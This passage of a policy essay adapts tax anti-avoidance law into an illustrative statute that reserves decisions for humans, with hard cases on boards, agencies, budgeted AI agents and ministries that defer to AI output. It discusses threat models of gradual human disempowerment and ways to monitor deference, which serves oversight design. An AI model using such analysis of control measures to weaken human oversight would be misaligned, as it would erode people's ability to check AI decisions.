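An AI law also needs a baseline, because deference to a model can be detected only by comparing an officer's decisions with independent ones. A tax law can often do without one, since a deduction appears on the tax return. Arnold is wary of baselines because a court that has to work out what the taxpayer would otherwise have done may reject the case before it considers purpose or abuse.

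Arnold includes a purpose test because legitimate and abusive transactions both reduce tax, so an authority can't tell them apart by their tax results. This reason is weaker for AI because the deference rate distinguishes Lender A from Lender B, although override rates do not.

### The clause

The clause below is only an illustration, with three versions of the test in square brackets. The Schedule is a list at the end of the statute.

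> **Illustration: decisions reserved to human beings**
>
> (1) Only a human being may make a decision listed in the Schedule. The Schedule states what each reservation protects.
>
> (2) This section covers any arrangement in which an AI system's output reaches a person before they decide, determines which cases reach them, or takes effect without them. An arrangement includes a course of conduct, a failure to act, and a series of steps that would make little sense without one another.
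>
> (3) An arrangement breaks this section if it defeats what the reservation protects and
>
> [A: one of its main purposes was to appear to comply without having a person decide.]
>
> [B: the final decisions usually follow the AI system where a person's own judgment would differ.]
>
> [C: both A and B are true.]
>
> (4) To apply B or C, the regulator compares the final decisions with those of qualified people who have not seen the output.
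>
> (5) If an arrangement breaks this section, the regulator shall treat the AI system as having made the decisions, and shall order whatever reasonably restores what the reservation protects.
>
> (6) The regulator shall use this section only where no more specific rule settles the matter. It shall first hear the organization and then give written reasons. Anyone affected by its order may appeal to a court.

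Subsection (1) follows the Canadian inquiry into a provision's purpose, except that the legislature states the purpose in advance. Otherwise, Arnold warns, judges who read the rest of a tax law literally will find that any arrangement within its wording also fits its purpose, and the GAAR will never apply.

Subsection (2) opens with a relevance threshold like the one in section 7701(o). This threshold replaces the tax-benefit condition, which Arnold thinks should be easy to satisfy. The definition of an arrangement borrows "course of conduct" from the Irish GAAR, perhaps the broadest that Arnold reviews, and its last part comes from the American interdependence test. Arnold advises drafters to consider omissions, such as letting an option expire.

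In subsection (3), version A uses the "one of the main purposes" wording found in Britain and Canada. Version B adapts the American requirement of a real change in economic position. Version C combines them but is more lenient than the American rule, because a regulator has to prove failure on both halves of the test, while an American taxpayer loses by failing either one.

Subsection (4) has no close model in tax. Subsection (5) follows Arnold's advice that an authority should do more than ignore the offending step. If an owner transfers property to a relative in a way that avoids tax on the gain, ignoring the transfer leaves the owner holding the property and owing no tax. Similarly, ignoring an officer's empty signature doesn't give the applicant a human decision.

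Subsection (6) makes the clause a last resort and lets anyone affected appeal, as Arnold recommends. It also relies on the regulator to act, just as the IMF's sample relies on the tax authority. RegFollower explains that the sample has no effect in a particular case until the tax authority makes a determination.

The table applies the three versions to four cases.

| Case | A: purpose | B: effects | C: both |
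|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A board adopts every recommendation of an AI strategy system after real discussion | Complies | Probably complies, but the regulator has too few decisions to measure | Complies |
| 2. An agency's override rate falls from 12% to 1% over three years, though nobody changed a procedure or meant to avoid anything | Complies | Breaks the limit if officials now follow the model against their own judgment | Complies |
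| 3. Managers set an AI agent's budget and goals and never see its purchases | Probably complies | Breaks the limit if the law reserves each purchase, but may comply if it reserves spending policy | Probably complies |
| 4. A ministry has officials sign visa refusals unread, and the regulator answers to the same government | Breaks the limit | Breaks the limit | Breaks the limit |

### A board that always agrees

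Suppose the Schedule allows only the directors to decide whether to close a factory or buy another company, so that people keep power over such choices. An AI system makes twelve recommendations a year. The directors discuss each one for an afternoon and adopt all twelve.

Tax judges often have to decide whether a board is really in charge. In Britain and Australia, a company's tax residence can depend on where people exercise its "central management and control", so some groups appoint directors abroad. According to Mondaq's summary of the British cases, directors still make the decision when they take advice, even if the matter began with an adviser's proposal. They don't make it if someone dictates to them or if they fail to consider the matter independently.

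In *Bywater*, a 2016 case, the High Court of Australia considered whether somebody had usurped the boards' functions. Dabner (2016) explains that the foreign directors had met only to rubber-stamp decisions that a man named Gould had made in Australia. In a British case described in Ross Martin's *Ex-director control shifts corporate residency*, a director signed documents when told to, and nothing showed that he had the information to decide for himself. The board in the first hard case differs from both because its directors consider each recommendation.

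The residence cases leave two difficulties. First, the signs of a rubber stamp may not appear when the advice is good. Tax Journal's *Development Securities and company residency* reports that a British tribunal looked for directors who disregarded their duties, for instance by acting against the company's interests. Directors who follow a good AI system may never do that, however little they think. Second, judges disagree about such boards even when the advisers are human. Before the appeal in *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020), one tribunal had found three Jersey companies resident in the United Kingdom, and a second had placed them in Jersey. Collyer Bristow (2021) reports that the appeal judges all rejected the second tribunal's reasons but disagreed about whether the first had made other mistakes.

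The other difficulty is where the directors get their information. Under the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines, which cover dealings within multinational groups, a company controls a risk only if it is capable of making decisions about the risk and actually makes them (*TPG2022 Chapter I paragraph 1.65* (2022)). If the strategy system also writes the board papers, forecasts the sales and summarizes the objections, the directors can have a lively discussion without learning anything that might lead them to disagree with it.

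An effects test can't settle this from the board's record. If the directors were prepared to reject one recommendation in ten, they would still adopt all twelve in about 28% of years (0.9 to the twelfth power). A better check would be for the directors to write down a provisional choice before they see the system's recommendation, using papers it didn't prepare. If some of those choices differ from the recommendation and the directors can explain why they changed their minds, the board has decided. On the facts given, the board should pass, because a person who hears good advice and accepts it for their own reasons is still deciding.

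### An agency that stops disagreeing

In the second case, a benefits agency's officials override its model in 12% of claims in the first year and in 1% three years later. The Schedule reserves these decisions for officials so that they will use their own judgment and stay able to do so.

The agency passes under version A, and therefore under version C, because nobody meant to avoid anything. Under version B, the result depends on why the overrides fell. Suppose that in the first year, officials deciding without the model disagreed with it in 150 of 1,000 claims, and the agency overrode it in 120 of those. The agency deferred to the model in the other 30, a deference rate of 20%. If officials deciding alone would still disagree in 150 claims but the agency now overrides only 10, the rate has risen to 93%, and the agency has broken the limit.

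If officials deciding alone now disagree with the model on only 12 claims and the agency overrides 10, the rate is about 17%. The model may have improved, or the officials may have started deciding claims more as it does. To find out, the regulator can give today's officials the first-year claims without the model's answers. If they again disagree with those answers about 150 times, their judgment hasn't changed, so the model or the mix of claims must have. If they disagree only 40 times, their judgment has shifted toward the model's answers, though new instructions or better training could also explain the shift.

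*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows mathematically how people can lose control to a system that only advises them. In simplified notation, its index of disempowerment at time *t* is:

D = V₀ − E[Vₜ]

V₀ is what a person could have achieved alone at the start, judged by the aims they had then. E[Vₜ] is what they can expect to achieve, by those same aims, once the advice has changed how they act. Suppose the officials got 80 of 100 claims right before they had the model and get 85 right with it, but would now get only 65 right without it. The index would be 80 − 85 = −5, which looks like a gain, although the officials have come to depend on the model. The paper acknowledges a related limitation, which is that it keeps comparing people with how they were at the start even as their unassisted skill fades. A regulator who wants to protect competence therefore needs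 to test officials without the model as well as measure the agency's results.

Tax law fits this case poorly because it looks for a taxpayer who did something in a particular year to gain a benefit. Here authority shifts gradually to the model, with no transaction and nobody trying to avoid anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen across a whole society. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need human work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence, even if every organization is only responding to its own incentives. Firms and states that insist on human involvement may lose out to those that don't.

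*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process, a loop in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more, people lose the skill to challenge the results, and further delegation looks even more sensible. No one could be accused under a purpose test for gradual loss of control of this kind, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it.

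The hypothesis is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But a regulator doesn't have to accept the forecast to care about the agency, whose officials could stop judging claims even if AI never improved again.

The most direct reply is to test again at fixed intervals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority, and suggests tracking such losses over time. The clause could say:

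> (7) The regulator shall repeat the comparison in subsection (4) every year and compare the results with a baseline from before the organization first used the system.

The yearly test also gives the breach a date, which gradual drift otherwise lacks. If the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year and is equally likely to breach the clause at any point between tests, it will refuse an average of 5,000 claims between the breach and the next test. With a test every three years, the figure would be 15,000. Since nobody intended the drift, the first failed test should lead to an order to change the process rather than a penalty.

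Re-testing needs a fixed standard. Arnold notes that GAARs that target "abnormal" transactions can fail because a scheme may spread so widely before the authorities notice it that taxpayers can call it normal. Similarly, if the AI test compared each agency with what a reasonable agency does, all agencies could lower their standards together and still pass.

Even annual tests of each agency could miss what worries Kulveit and colleagues most, that people will lose influence over the economy as a whole. Five hundred organizations might each hand a little decision-making to AI systems and still pass. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring totals, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. A regulator could publish such figures from the filings it already collects, but the clause doesn't let it order anyone to reduce them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits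 on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable the delegation, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit.

### An agent with a budget

In the third case, managers give an AI agent $2 million a year and a set of goals, and it makes 4,000 purchases that they never see. Version A hardly applies, since nobody has added a human step for show. The managers wanted to save time, and they don't claim to have chosen the printers.

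Under version B, the answer depends on what the Schedule reserves. If it reserves each purchase, the agent has broken the limit 4,000 times. If it reserves spending policy, the managers can say they decided when they set the goals. People routinely accept this from human organizations, where a mayor can decide to repair the schools without ever seeing an invoice for paint.

The managers' argument would fail under the OECD's guidelines. According to *TPG2022 Chapter I paragraph 1.66* (2022), neither holding a meeting to formally approve a decision nor "the setting of the policy environment" is enough to show control over a risk. This rule makes sense for deciding which company in a group manages a particular risk and should earn the profit from it. But a delegation limit meant to keep power with people may be mainly about who sets the policy. In that case, copying the OECD's rule would treat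 the control the legislature wanted as insufficient.

How much the managers decided depends on how much they left open, as with the lender's board that set only a goal. Two competent agents told to "buy the listed canteen supplies at the lowest price" will buy nearly the same things, but they may buy different things if told to "improve staff morale". The regulator could run a second agent on the same instructions and measure how much of the $2 million it would spend differently.

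The managers also need a way to learn what their goals lead to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence as a practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Managers who never see any purchases will struggle to do the last two. They could still claim to have decided if they read a random sample of 100 purchases a year, plus the largest ones, and changed the goals when they disliked what they found. Approving every purchase would add little for the canteen supplies, and with 4,000 to approve, the managers would probably soon sign without looking.

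The agent would still fail a limit that reserves each purchase decision for a person so that suppliers can argue their case to someone. Having a budget in place does not give a supplier that loses a contract a person to argue with.

### A government that wants the delegation

The fourth case is legally the easiest. A ministry's model refuses visas, officials sign the letters without reading them, and an internal memo says the ministry "just needs names on the refusals". The ministry breaks the limit under all three versions. But the minister who approved the model can dismiss the regulator's head at will, and no one in government ever brings a case against the ministry.

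Tax law assumes that the state wants the revenue. Arnold says the authority has to apply a GAAR because nobody can expect taxpayers to apply it against themselves. The visa ministry is in the taxpayer's position here, and the regulator works for the same government.

A government may have strong reasons to want the delegation. Kulveit and colleagues list competition with other states, cheaper administration and tighter control. An AI system under a government's control doesn't build its own power base or refuse an order out of conscience, as an official might. They also argue that states have had to listen to citizens partly because states depend on them for taxes, labor and military service. A state that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now.

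One reply is to let the people affected enforce the limit themselves. Arnold would give anyone affected by a GAAR the right to appeal against it. An AI law could turn that protection around, so that people can also invoke the rule:

> (8) Anyone affected by a reserved decision, or an organization that represents such people, may ask a court to apply this section to a public body. The court may order the body to disclose its records and to allow a blind re-decision.

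Organizations matter here because a refused applicant abroad may have neither the money nor the evidence to sue. For example, two organizations brought the challenge to the British Home Office's visa-sorting tool.

A right to sue works only if judges are independent and the government obeys them. It works badly for secret military or intelligence decisions, since people can't challenge a decision they never hear about. The government may also persuade the legislature to repeal the limit. No clause can prevent that, but a repeal at least happens in public, while officials can sign refusals they haven't read for years without anyone outside the ministry knowing.

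Another reply is to put the enforcer outside the government it checks. New York State's auditors, for example, found many potential violations that New York City's own department had missed. A national legislature could appoint an auditor for a fixed term, guarantee the auditor's budget, and require the auditor to publish each ministry's deference rate. This helps less if one party controls both the legislature and the ministries, or if the auditor relies on the ministries' AI supplier to analyze the records.

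Some delegations by a state harm nobody in particular. If a finance ministry adopts an AI system's budget every year without serious discussion, citizens may lose influence over public spending, but no single citizen can point to a refused application. For such decisions, the legislature should also give the auditor and a minority of its own members the right to sue, so that a governing majority can't block every case.
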